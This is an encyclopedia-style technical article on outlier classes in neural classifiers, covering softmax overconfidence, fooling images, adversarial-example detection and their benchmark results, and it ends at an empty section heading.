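# Outlier classes in neural classifiers: detecting out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

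## What an outlier class is and how it is trained

A neural classifier is a network that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A network for handwritten digits has ten labels, and it assigns one of them to every image, even a letter of the alphabet or television static. An outlier class is an extra output, added to the K outputs for the real labels and trained on examples that the classifier should reject. When this output scores highest, the system rejects the input instead of labelling it. The idea dates from around 1990, and papers also call the extra output a background, reject, dustbin, garbage, junk or null class. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues used "outlier class" for an output that they trained on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly altered to cause a mistake.

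*An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks* (Vasconcelos, 1995) illustrates the need to reject unfamiliar inputs with the "dog-paw test", a thought experiment by Smieja and Mühlenbein. A digit reader with a pen and a drawing board is left unattended, and a dog puts its paw on the board. The system should reject the paw, but an ordinary network may well report a digit, and its training doesn't determine which one. This failure matters more in a factory, where a monitoring network has to raise an alarm when sensor readings are unlike any in its training data.

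### Why softmax leaves no room for "none of these"

The last layer of a classifier produces K raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Softmax probabilities over K real labels sum to one, so at least one label always gets a probability of 1/K or more. A less obvious fault is that adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. An input that resembles none of the classes may produce low logits for all of them, but the probabilities don't reflect this because they depend only on the differences between logits.

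Denker and Burges (1992) describe this problem in *Image Segmentation and Recognition*, based on their work on a ZIP code reader at AT&T Bell Laboratories. One envelope read 35133, but the top stroke of the 5 had come loose and touched the 1 beside it. If the image is cut in the wrong place, the stroke and the 1 form a good 7, leaving a 5 without its top. A person sees that the topless 5 is a poor digit and so prefers the other cut. Softmax gave the fragment a probability of nearly 100% of being a 5, because it computes the probability of each digit on the assumption that the input is a digit. Dividing by the total over all digits removes the information about whether the fragment is a digit at all.

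The exponential makes this worse by turning a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The network assigned its top digit an average probability of 91% on the noise, compared with 86% on real digits that it misclassified.

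Vasconcelos gives a geometric reason for such confidence. Ordinary training puts boundaries between the classes, where they reduce errors, but nothing in it favors boundaries around the classes. In a two-dimensional test problem, the classifier confidently labeled points at the far edges of the plane, even though these were the least like the training data. Its confidence fell below the acceptance threshold only for points between the training clusters.

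### What the extra output changes

An outlier class adds one logit, $z_{K+1}$, and one term to the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K} + e^{z_{K+1}}}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K+1$$

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and horses produces the logits below for a photograph of a cat and one of a truck. The outlier logit is 3 in both cases to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Photograph | Logits: cat, dog, horse | Softmax over three outputs | Softmax with an outlier logit of 3 |
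|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6, 5, 4 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, outlier 0.032 |
| Truck | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.237, 0.087, 0.032, outlier 0.644 |

A classifier with three outputs gives both photographs a 66.5% probability of being a cat. Each of the truck's logits is lower than the cat's by four, and the three-way softmax cancels this constant difference. The fourth logit, for the outlier class, does not shift with the other three, so adding it makes the probabilities depend on how high the others are relative to it. The classifier then still labels the cat as a cat, but labels the truck as an outlier. In a trained network the outlier logit also varies with the input, which helps further if it rises for trucks and falls for cats.

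### The training procedure

Training needs no new machinery. It is ordinary classification with one more label.

1. Collect training outliers, the examples that stand in for whatever the classifier should later reject. They may be random patterns, photographs of other things, letters for a digit reader, or inputs that someone has generated for the purpose.
2. Give every one of them the label K+1, however little they have in common.
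3. Mix them with the ordinary training data and minimise cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, over the whole mixture.
4. Choose the mixing ratio, that is, how many outliers to use for each ordinary example.

With n ordinary examples $x_i$, whose labels are $y_i$, and m training outliers $u_j$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n+m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_{K+1}(u_j)\right]$$

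For a single example, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the current probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the right label and 0 for the rest. If the truck in the table were a training outlier, the slopes would be 0.237 for cat, 0.087 for dog, 0.032 for horse and −0.356 for the outlier output. A training step moves against the slope. It therefore raises the outlier logit and lowers the other three, cat most of all because cat was the likeliest mistake. The cat photograph pulls the outlier logit down, though only weakly, since the outlier probability there is already 0.032. (Uniform-output training, the main rival, uses the same outliers without a new output: it trains the K existing outputs towards equal probabilities on them.)

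Collecting the outliers is the hard part. When Vasconcelos surrounded the clusters in the two-dimensional problem with hand-placed negative points, the decision regions closed around the clusters. But the digit images in the same thesis had 384 pixels, and no practical number of examples can surround a class in 384 dimensions. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) describes the method as assuming that if the network gives the training outliers a high outlier probability, then for every other unknown input the outlier output will also be higher than the output for any known class. The loss does not enforce this for unknown inputs outside the training set.

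The mixing ratio has a more predictable effect. In a network that fits its data perfectly, doubling the number of outliers doubles the odds of the outlier class for every input, which amounts to adding ln 2, about 0.69, to the outlier logit. If the truck's outlier logit had been 1.5 instead of 3, the cat class would have won with a logit of 2. Doubling the number of outliers, without changing their kind, would raise the outlier logit to 2.19, and the outlier class would win. The classifier rejects inputs from the known classes if the ratio is too high and accepts outliers if it is too low. Weighting the second sum in the loss has the same effect as changing the ratio, and some engineers do that instead.

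### Two ways to reject

The simplest rule rejects an input if the outlier class has the largest of the K+1 outputs. This rule has no threshold to adjust, and how readily it rejects inputs depends on the mixing ratio chosen before training.

The alternative is to compute a detection score for each input and compare it with a threshold. The obvious score is the outlier probability $p_{K+1}$. In the variant of the example with an outlier logit of 1.5, the truck gets 0.474 for cat and 0.287 for the outlier class, so the largest-output rule accepts it as a cat, but rejecting every input with $p_{K+1}$ above 0.2 would exclude it. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists a method that subtracts the highest probability among the K real classes from the outlier probability. With a threshold of zero, this score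 is equivalent to the largest-output rule.

Thresholds have the practical advantage that an engineer can shift them to offset a change in the mixing ratio. In a perfectly fitted network, this correction is exact, because changing the ratio multiplies the outlier odds of every input by the same factor and leaves the ranking of inputs by outlier probability unchanged. In real networks, the correction is only approximate, because the ratio also affects what the network fits well. Still, a poor result under the largest-output rule may mean only that the cutoff was badly placed.

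### Four problems that share the word "reject"

Researchers use several names for closely related tasks, and Salehi and colleagues complain that the fields studying them have developed in isolation. The kind of input matters more than the task's name for judging an outlier class.

Open-set recognition is the task of labelling inputs from known classes correctly while rejecting inputs from classes that were not in the training data. Researchers usually test it by training a classifier on K of a dataset's N classes and testing it on all N. The cat, dog and horse classifier should reject a zebra, for example, but this is difficult because a zebra shares most of its features with a horse.

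Other inputs are unrelated to the task, such as noise, a page of text or a landscape. Most tests of out-of-distribution detection take their outliers from a different dataset. Unrelated inputs are often easier to detect, but they vary so widely that the outliers collected for training can cover only a small part of the range.

Unlike noise or pictures of zebras, adversarial examples are deliberately designed. A person looking at an altered photograph of a cat still sees a cat, so "none of these" is the wrong description, and rejection is a fallback for a network that cannot reliably give the correct label. An attacker who knows about the outlier class can also search for alterations that keep its output low.

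An outlier class should not flag inputs that are ambiguous between known classes. Denker and LeCun, in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, plotted the outputs of a digit network against each other. Zeros and ones separated cleanly, with a small rejection region between them, while threes and fives were very hard to distinguish. A scrawl halfway between 3 and 5 is certainly a digit, so it should produce high logits for both classes and a low outlier logit.

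The remedy for ambiguity is the reject option, associated with the engineer C. K. Chow, in which the classifier declines to answer when its highest class probability, $p$, falls below a threshold determined by the costs. Denker and Burges describe a customer who pays $1 for each percent of the mail that the machine reads correctly, charges $10 for each percent it misreads, and neither pays nor charges for mail it rejects. If the probabilities are accurate, accepting an envelope is profitable when $p - 10(1-p)$ is positive, which means $p$ must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. With a $20 penalty, the threshold rises to about 95%. Denker and Burges set the threshold by testing values against the cost model on real mail, which does not require accurate probabilities.

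### The baseline and the two measures

The simplest detector needs no outliers and no extra output. Hendrycks and Gimpel took an ordinary trained network and used its highest softmax probability as the detection score, accepting inputs that score high. This can work despite the 91% on noise, because detection requires only that familiar inputs tend to score higher than unfamiliar ones, and they usually do. An outlier class has to beat this maximum-softmax baseline to justify its extra data. The baseline can fail, as it does with the truck and the cat in the table, which both score 0.665, so no threshold separates them. It also cannot distinguish an unfamiliar input from an ambiguous digit, because both produce a low maximum.

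Accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors because, if 99% of inputs are in-distribution, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random out-of-distribution one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1.

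A deployed system needs a threshold for accepting inputs, so many papers also report FPR95 (lower is better). This is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different FPR95s. Suppose one detector scores 90% of outliers below every familiar input and the other 10% above every familiar input. Its AUROC is 0.90 and its FPR95 is 10%. A second detector scores 80% of familiar inputs above all outliers, and the scores of the remaining 20% have the same distribution as the outliers' scores. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but its FPR95 is 75%, because a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs must accept three quarters of that 20%, and therefore three quarters of the outliers.

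The baseline has a high AUROC in many settings. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 0.95 against photographs of scenes and 0.97 against noise. For the MNIST network, the figure was 0.96 against handwritten characters from other alphabets but 0.85 against printed letters. Results on text were less consistent. A newsgroup classifier trained without five of the twenty subjects reached 0.75 on those five. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* reached only 0.61 at detecting words from weblogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed to the similarity between weblog prose and newswire. AUROC varies so much with how closely the out-of-distribution data resemble the training data that a score means little unless the dataset is named.

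### Where the idea came from

The earliest "none of the above" output was not trained. According to Dhamija and colleagues, *Handwritten character recognition using neural network architectures* (Matan, Kiang and colleagues, 1990) added a constant term $e^{\alpha}$ to the softmax denominator, which is the same as adding an output whose logit is always α. The loss then stays high until the correct logit rises above α, and an input whose logits are all below α gets a low probability for every real class. The table above uses this method with a constant of 3.

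Denker and Burges built a similar "junk" category into the ZIP code reader. Their formulas had assumed that every image was a ZIP code, so the best of the 100,000 possible five-digit readings always got a probability of at least one in 100,000, even when the image contained no ZIP code. They fixed the junk output at −0.8, on a scale where ordinary outputs normally ranged from −1 to +1. Because the junk output always took a small share of the probability, training could keep improving the score by raising the other outputs without limit, and Denker and Burges had to add a slight downward drift to stop that.

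Training on examples of what to reject, or "negative training", has a separate origin, which Vasconcelos traces to Linden and Kindermann in 1989. Vasconcelos describes two forms of it. One adds a rejection unit for random patterns, and the other trains all the ordinary outputs to stay low on them. Bromley and Denker (1993) applied the approach to handwritten digits in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*.

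Vasconcelos also tested negative training, using 1,000 handwritten digits for training, random patterns as the outliers, and 7,800 handwritten letters as the out-of-distribution inputs. The networks accepted an input only when the top output led the others by a set margin. At a margin of 0.25, negative training raised the share of letters rejected from 25% to 36% and lowered the share of digits read correctly from 88.2% to 86.2%. At a margin of 0.65, it lowered the share of letters rejected from 64% to 60%. These were the best results the approach gave. The test was harsh, since nobody can tell a handwritten O from a zero without context. The thesis describes ten output units, which suggests that the networks were trained to lower their outputs on outliers rather than to use a rejection unit. Both forms have the weakness that random patterns look nothing like letters.

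The modern outlier class combines the extra output with real negative examples. Dhamija and colleagues describe it as the Matan design with α computed for each input instead of held constant. It became standard in object detectors, which first propose many candidate regions in a photograph and then classify each one. Most regions contain nothing of interest, so the classifier requires a background class, and the training photographs supply many examples of background. On academic benchmarks, the test photographs contain the same sort of background, so the assumption that the training outliers are representative holds by construction. The assumption may fail outside these benchmarks, and as of 2018 Dhamija and colleagues knew of no formal test of a background class on kinds of input missing from its training.

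## Fooling images as an extra class

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tested an outlier class harder than object-detection benchmarks do. They retrained a network with an extra class for images that had fooled it, then searched for new images that would fool the retrained network.

### How evolution produced the images

A fooling image is one that people can't recognize but a classifier labels with high confidence. Unlike the usual adversarial example, it need not start from a real photograph. Nguyen and colleagues made fooling images for LeNet, which misclassified 0.94% of MNIST digits, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection.

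Their evolutionary algorithm keeps one champion image for each class, the one the network has given the highest probability for that class so far. At each step it picks an image at random, mutates it and runs the result through the network. The mutant replaces the champion of any class for which it gets a higher probability. The search uses only the network's output probabilities.

Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel mutates separately, and the results resemble television static. The other encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. A single mutation can change the whole picture, and functions such as sines and Gaussians give the picture repetition and symmetry. They had hoped for recognisable pictures, because visitors to the website PicBreeder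 had bred some with CPPNs by repeatedly selecting the images they liked.

For the digit network, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like digits. On ImageNet, direct encoding reached a median of only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although it produced images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. CPPN images reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on photographs it classifies correctly is 86.7%, so the maximum-softmax baseline would be unlikely to distinguish CPPN images from these photographs.

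Many CPPN images contain some features of their class. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. The evolutionary algorithm only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the other 999, so the image doesn't have to show a whole starfish.

### Why classifiers leave so much room for them

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that these networks are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given an input, $p(y \mid x)$, but not how likely the input itself is. Such a classifier divides the whole input space among its classes, and the region it assigns to a class may be far larger than the region that class's examples occupy.

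Kardan and Stanley (2016), in *Fitted Learning*, illustrate this with fruit. Suppose the training data are two apples weighing 0.2 and 0.25 kg and two watermelons weighing 5.25 and 7.3 kg. A classifier that puts the boundary midway between the nearest examples calls everything above 2.75 kg a watermelon, including a 50 kg object. Its confidence can also grow with distance from the boundary. If the probability of "watermelon" is

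$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - 2.75)}}$$

for a weight of x kg, the 5.25 kg watermelon gets 92%, while the 50 kg object gets a probability within $10^{-20}$ of one.

The networks in Vasconcelos's two-dimensional problem had the same fault, and extra layers do not fix it. When Kardan and Stanley trained networks on two concentric circles, one per class, a deeper network learned a better boundary between the circles but still assigned the empty middle and everything outside the circles to one of the two classes.

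These regions partly overlap from one network to another. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a second AlexNet from a different random start, the two networks gave the same top label to 64% of the images evolved against either one. When they averaged the outputs of three different architectures, evolution still produced images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

An extra class can cover some of this input space. If the fruit classifier gets a third output, trained on 50 kg objects, it can learn to reject very heavy objects. It may still call a 2 kg object an apple, since no outlier came from the weight range between the two fruits. Kardan and Stanley object that choosing accurate outliers requires knowing the process that generates the real data, and that the set of possible outliers is usually so large that it unbalances the training set.

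Kardan and Stanley's alternative gives each class several outputs, which compete within one softmax during training. At test time, the outputs for each class are multiplied together, so the score is high only where they agree. With two outputs per class and a score scaled to a maximum of one, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 score 1, while 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.36. Far from the training data, the outputs tend to disagree. In 200 attempts to produce an MNIST fooling image with over 99% confidence, Kardan and Stanley succeeded every time against an ordinary network and 47% of the time against theirs. The two networks were equally accurate on digits. This is real progress for a method that uses no outliers, but a 47% success rate is still high enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

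Nguyen and colleagues suggested using a generative model, which also estimates how probable the input is. That estimate could be used to discount a confident label on an improbable image, but the generative models of the time could not handle ImageNet. Schott, Rauber and colleagues later tested the idea on digits in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). They trained a separate generative model for each digit and added a constant to every class score, so that the class probabilities become similar when no model fits the image. Starting from noise, they searched for images that each classifier labelled with at least 90% confidence. The search produced unrecognisable images for a standard network and for one trained to resist adversarial examples, but none for the generative classifier. Adding the constant to an ordinary network made no difference, presumably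 because the search can raise the winning logit until the constant is negligible. The generative approach scaled badly, and a preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### The retraining loop on MNIST

Nguyen and colleagues put their fooling images in an extra class, n+1, and trained a new network on the enlarged dataset. They then evolved new CPPN images to fool that network, added them to the same class and trained again. They took 20 images from each evolutionary run, half from the first generation and half from the last, so the class included crude early patterns as well as successful ones.

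The first batch of 6,000 training images made the eleventh class about as large as a digit class. Each later round added 1,000. By the fifteenth network, the class held 19,000 of the 79,000 training images, about a quarter, and evolution still produced new images with a median confidence of 99.15%. The median had fallen to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but it returned above 97% for the next network each time. Error on real digits rose only from 0.94% to 0.95%.

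The failure is easy to miss in the ordinary validation figures. The fifteenth network's error was 0.95% on 10,000 digits and 0.79% on the full validation set, which also contained 2,300 fooling images from earlier rounds. Those rates imply about 95 errors on the digits and 97 in total, so the network missed about two of the 2,300 fooling images. The outlier class therefore worked almost perfectly on images that evolution had already found, but these figures don't measure how well it detected new ones.

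### One round on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class and trained a new AlexNet, which took about ten days. When they evolved new CPPN images to fool this network, its median confidence in them was 11.7%, down from 88.1%. Error on the original photographs stayed at 42.6%.

"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" suggests that the extra class worked better on ImageNet than on MNIST because CPPN images are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits. This is plausible, since an MNIST digit is itself a few smooth strokes on a plain background. But in validation, the MNIST networks separated digits from existing CPPN images very well, and they failed only on new ones. The difference must therefore lie in what a new search can find. On MNIST, evolution could apparently still find CPPN patterns unlike those in the extra class,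 while on ImageNet the class covered most of what the search produced.

A test on images from PicBreeder supports this reading. Nguyen and colleagues gave the retrained AlexNet 70 CPPN images that people had bred there to be recognisable. It put 45 of them (64%) in the extra class, although it had never been trained on CPPN images of this sort. They concluded that the network had learned features common to CPPN images in general, which would explain why evolution, confined to CPPNs, had trouble fooling it.

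This is a mixed result for an outlier class. The class generalised beyond its training examples, but to a style of drawing. Nguyen and colleagues count the 45 labels as correct because the images did come from CPPNs. Someone who wanted the system to reject only meaningless pictures would count many of those labels as mistakes. Testing recognisable drawings made by other means would have helped show whether the class responded to CPPNs in particular or to anything that doesn't look like a photograph.

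The size of the extra class also mattered on ImageNet. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, so the fooling class was roughly seven times as large as the others. Nguyen and colleagues report that without this imbalance, retraining did not prevent fooling, though they give no figures. On MNIST, over-representing the fooling class did not help.

Part of the effect could be the shift in odds from any change in the mixing ratio, but that shift is probably too small to explain the result. Suppose a network with a normal-sized extra class had still given new fooling images 88.1% confidence, with all the remaining probability on the extra class. Making the class seven times as large would multiply its odds by seven and cut the 88.1% to about 51%, still far above 11.7%. Evolution could then search for images that score higher under the new odds. The larger class probably changed what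 the network learned, either through its greater weight in the loss or because 9,000 images are more varied than 1,300. Repeating 1,300 images seven times would have separated these two explanations.

### What the experiment left open

The ImageNet result rests on one round of retraining. Unlike on MNIST, Nguyen and colleagues did not go on to evolve images against a third network. They also attacked the retrained network only with CPPN images, and not with their two other methods, direct encoding and gradient ascent. Gradient ascent, which adjusts the pixels to raise the probability of a chosen class, had reached 99.99% on the original AlexNet. There is no obvious reason why an extra class that recognises the CPPN style would stop either method.

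A low median also shows only that one search failed within its budget. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) reran the evolutionary attacks. Direct encoding reached a median of 25.9% on AlexNet with the original settings, close to the 2014 figure, but 99.9% with about six times as many queries per class. ImageNet networks had appeared to resist static mostly because the search stopped early, which could also explain some of the drop to 11.7%.

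Gupta and colleagues also repeated the retraining on AlexNet and two newer networks, the deeper convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They added a 1,001st class with 10,000 training images. They used the two evolutionary attacks and their own, SPOOF, which starts from a black image, changes one random colour value at a time and keeps each change that raises the probability of the target class. SPOOF altered under 4% of the pixels on average. The table gives the networks' median confidence on newly made fooling images before and after retraining.

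| Network | CPPN images | Direct encoding, larger budget | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% → 84.0% | 99.9% → 99.7% | 96.9% → 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% → 60.1% | 79.5% → 2.6% | 98.0% → 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% → 75.4% | 99.5% → 99.95% | 99.6% → 99.99% |

Retraining clearly succeeded only for ResNet-50 against directly encoded images. Gupta and colleagues allowed three times as many queries against the retrained networks, so the small rises under SPOOF don't mean that retraining made them more vulnerable.

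This is only a partial replication. Nguyen and colleagues trained the whole network, but Gupta and colleagues retrained just the final layer, so their extra output had to rely on features the network had learned for telling photographs apart. On AlexNet, with a similar number of fooling images, full training lowered the CPPN median from 88.1% to 11.7%, while final-layer training lowered it from 90.8% to 84.0%. The protection presumably came from new features in the lower layers. It is not known whether full retraining would protect a ResNet or a transformer, or what effect further rounds would have.

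Other work has found the same gap between old and new images. In *AdvFoolGen*, Ding, Thakur and Li (2020) trained a generator to turn CIFAR-10 photographs into visibly distorted ones and gave a classifier an eleventh class for them. The class caught about 95% of the distorted images in one test, but between 27% and 58% got past it when the generator attacked again. The distorted images kept some colours and patterns of the originals, so they were not pure fooling images. Ding and colleagues also counted any image classified outside the eleventh class as a success for the attack.

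Fooling images also exist for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) made images that each outscored nearly all the real photographs for 25 ImageNet labels. They then trained a separate network to detect such images, and it was 99% accurate on test images made by the same procedure. Given the MNIST experiment, that accuracy is little evidence of how well the detector would handle images optimized to evade it.

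Detectors without an extra class can also miss fooling images. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) distorted images heavily while keeping the network's confidence in the original label at almost 100%. Maximum softmax flagged none of them, as expected, since the attack optimises the probability that this detector uses. A detector that measured how far the network's internal features lay from those of the training data flagged them all, until Borji included that distance in the attack.

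## Adversarial examples as a class of their own

Nguyen and colleagues filled their extra class with images that people can't recognise. Three years later, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) filled one with adversarial examples in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. A classifier with such a class has to detect the alteration in an image, regardless of what the image shows.

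Most of their experiments use two attacks. The fast gradient sign method works out, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would raise the classifier's loss L. It then moves every pixel by the same amount, ε, in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The saliency-map attack ranks pixels by how much changing each one would push the prediction toward a chosen wrong label, then changes the highest-ranked ones one after another. On MNIST it changed about 20 of a digit's 784 pixels on average, while the gradient method can change them all.

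### The argument from distributions

Grosse and colleagues justify the outlier class with a short proof by contradiction. Let $D_{real}$ be the true distribution of inputs in a class, $D_{train}$ the approximation the classifier has learned, and $D_{adv}$ the distribution of adversarial examples made from that class. $D_{adv}$ is consistent with $D_{real}$, because an altered 3 still belongs with the 3s. If $D_{adv}$ also equaled $D_{train}$, the classifier would label the adversarial examples correctly, but by definition it mislabels them. Adversarial examples must therefore differ statistically from the training data, and a detector should be able to learn the difference.

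The proof doesn't establish that adversarial examples lie outside the distribution, because a classifier can be wrong about an ordinary input. The MNIST network misread 0.8% of clean test digits. By the same reasoning, those digits would also lie outside the distribution, although they come from the same collection as the rest.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network on data whose distribution is known exactly. The inputs are random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, and the network classifies each point by which sphere it lies on. It made no errors on 20 million random points, but a search along the spheres found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere, which has a radius of 1. These points are exactly as probable as the ones the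 network classifies correctly, so checking whether an input fits the distribution gives no basis for flagging them.

Most adversarial examples for images probably lie off the data manifold (the set of realistic inputs). In *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022), Kindermans and Staats used an artificial visual task and restricted the attack to images the task could produce, and 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. The rest resembled ordinary mistakes on hard cases. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) also places ordinary adversarial examples off the manifold, but constructs others on or close to it.

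A measured difference between known attacks and clean data is thus evidence about those attacks only. Even if every possible attack produced examples that differ from clean data, each could differ in its own way. An outlier class needs these differences to have enough in common that training on examples of one attack helps the network detect others. $D_{adv}$ also depends on the classifier under attack. Adding an outlier class creates a new classifier, and attacking it produces new adversarial examples, just as evolutionary search produced new fooling images for each of Nguyen and colleagues' retrained networks.

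### From batches to single inputs

Grosse and colleagues first looked for the difference with a statistical test that compares a batch of suspect inputs with a batch of training data. The test measures whether inputs resemble their own batch more than the other one, and uses random resampling to estimate how large a gap chance would produce. On MNIST, it detected batches of 50 fast-gradient-sign examples and batches of 100 saliency-map examples in all 200 trials. It missed an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel, even with 500 examples. Blurring the digits moved them further from the training data than either main attack did, so a positive result doesn't distinguish an attack from other changes to the inputs.

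Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) confirmed in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* that the same test fails on CIFAR-10. When they tuned the comparison and included features from the classifier's second-to-last layer as well as raw pixels, they could detect six attacks in batches of 500 images, so the original test had been too weak to find a difference that existed. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, have since reduced the batch to ten images for moderately strong attacks.

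A batch test can't identify which inputs in the batch are adversarial, and an attacker can hide a few among many ordinary ones. Grosse and colleagues tried simple outlier detectors on single inputs, but many of these worked poorly on high-dimensional data. The classifier already handles such data, so they used it to detect adversarial inputs as well.

### The procedure and the results on digits

1. Train an ordinary classifier on clean data.
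2. Attack it, using the training inputs as starting points, and keep the adversarial examples.
3. Train a new classifier with an outlier class on batches that are two thirds clean and one third adversarial.
4. Attack the new classifier, starting from test inputs, and count the outcomes.

With ten digits sharing two thirds of each batch, the outlier class is about five times as large as any digit class.

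Each attack in the last step has one of three outcomes. The example is "detected" if the classifier picks the outlier class, "recovered" if it picks the original label, and an "error" if it picks another digit. Only errors help the attacker. The table shows results on MNIST when the test and training attacks are of the same kind. The training attacks used an ε of 0.275 or changed up to 200 pixels.

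| Attack on the new classifier | Detected | Recovered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.2 | 99.78% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.3 | 99.93% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.4 | 99.99% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Saliency map, up to 80 pixels | 83.76% | 0.02% | 16.22% |

Accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. In one case the network wrongly rejected 0.5% of clean digits, enough for false rejections to outnumber correct ones if attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is a saliency-map example. Out of 100,000 inputs, the network would reject about 84 of the 100 adversarial ones and about 500 clean ones, so only about one rejection in seven would be an attack.

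### Malware and blood samples

The outlier class failed on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps of which 5,560 are malicious. Grosse and colleagues described each app by 955 features with values of 0 or 1. The gradient method caused errors about 92% of the time both before and after retraining. This failure is strange because the attack gives these features fractional values, which a trivial check would catch. The batch test had also detected both attacks from 50 examples, so adversarial examples can evidently be detected as a group and still get past an outlier class.

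The saliency-map attack succeeded almost every time against the original malware network, changing 2.3 features on average. It succeeded just as often against the network retrained with an outlier class, but had to change 5.8. Grosse and colleagues count this as a 150% increase in the attacker's effort, though 5.8 features is still under 1% of the total. A cruder version of the attack, which needed 6.6 changes against the original network, failed completely against the retrained one even when allowed 90. The outlier class seems to have stopped the cruder attack without removing the mistakes that a better one could find.

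The MicroRNA data consist of five measurements for each of 3,966 blood-serum samples, 1,280 of them from breast cancer patients. On these data, only the gradient method was effective enough to test. The table gives results for logistic regression, which is a network with no hidden layer, and for a small neural network.

| ε | Logistic regression, no outlier class: error | With outlier class: detected | With outlier class: error | Neural network with outlier class: error |
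|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.6% | 16.7% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.4 | 57.1% | 64.6% | 5.9% | 10.4% |
| 0.6 | 84.1% | 64.9% | 32.3% | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 94.9% | 26.3% | 69.2% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 95.7% | 6.7% | 87.2% | 0.7% |

For logistic regression, the outlier class helped against small changes but did little against large ones, even though the model had trained on large ones. Grosse and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Logistic regression draws flat boundaries, which give each output a single convex region, so it can't reject inputs on opposite sides of the clean data while accepting those in between. The neural network doesn't have this limit and did far better. Both models lost about two percentage points of accuracy on clean samples.

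### Examples made on another network

An attacker who can't see inside a network can train a substitute, make adversarial examples against it, and try them on the original. Grosse and colleagues tested this with substitutes trained on the same data as the target, which favours the attacker. On MNIST, saliency-map examples caused 2.7% errors when made with an ordinary substitute and 6.7% when made with a substitute that had its own outlier class, both well below the 16.22% from the direct attack.

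On DREBIN, the outlier class had been useless against direct attacks, but it caught 98.6% of the adversarial examples made with an ordinary substitute network. The training outliers also came from an ordinary network trained on the same data, so the test mostly measured whether the classifier recognized examples similar to those outliers. When the substitute had its own outlier class, detection fell to 47.1% and errors rose to 35.8%.

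The MicroRNA neural network gave the most worrying result. At an ε of 1.0, a direct attack caused an error rate of 0.7%, but adversarial examples made using an ordinary neural network caused one of 24.8%. A direct attacker knows more about the target network and should do at least as well. The likely reason for the gap is that the fast gradient sign method only moves inputs away from the correct label. Against a network with an outlier class, it can raise the loss by moving an input into that class, where the attack fails. An ordinary substitute network has no outlier class, so examples made using it move towards the other diagnosis.

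The same weakness may have inflated the 99% detection rates on MNIST. The saliency-map figure is more informative, because Grosse and colleagues aimed that attack at the most probable wrong digit, never at the outlier class. They later added a note that optimisation-based attacks, which take more computation, can defeat the method.

### Training on one attack and facing another

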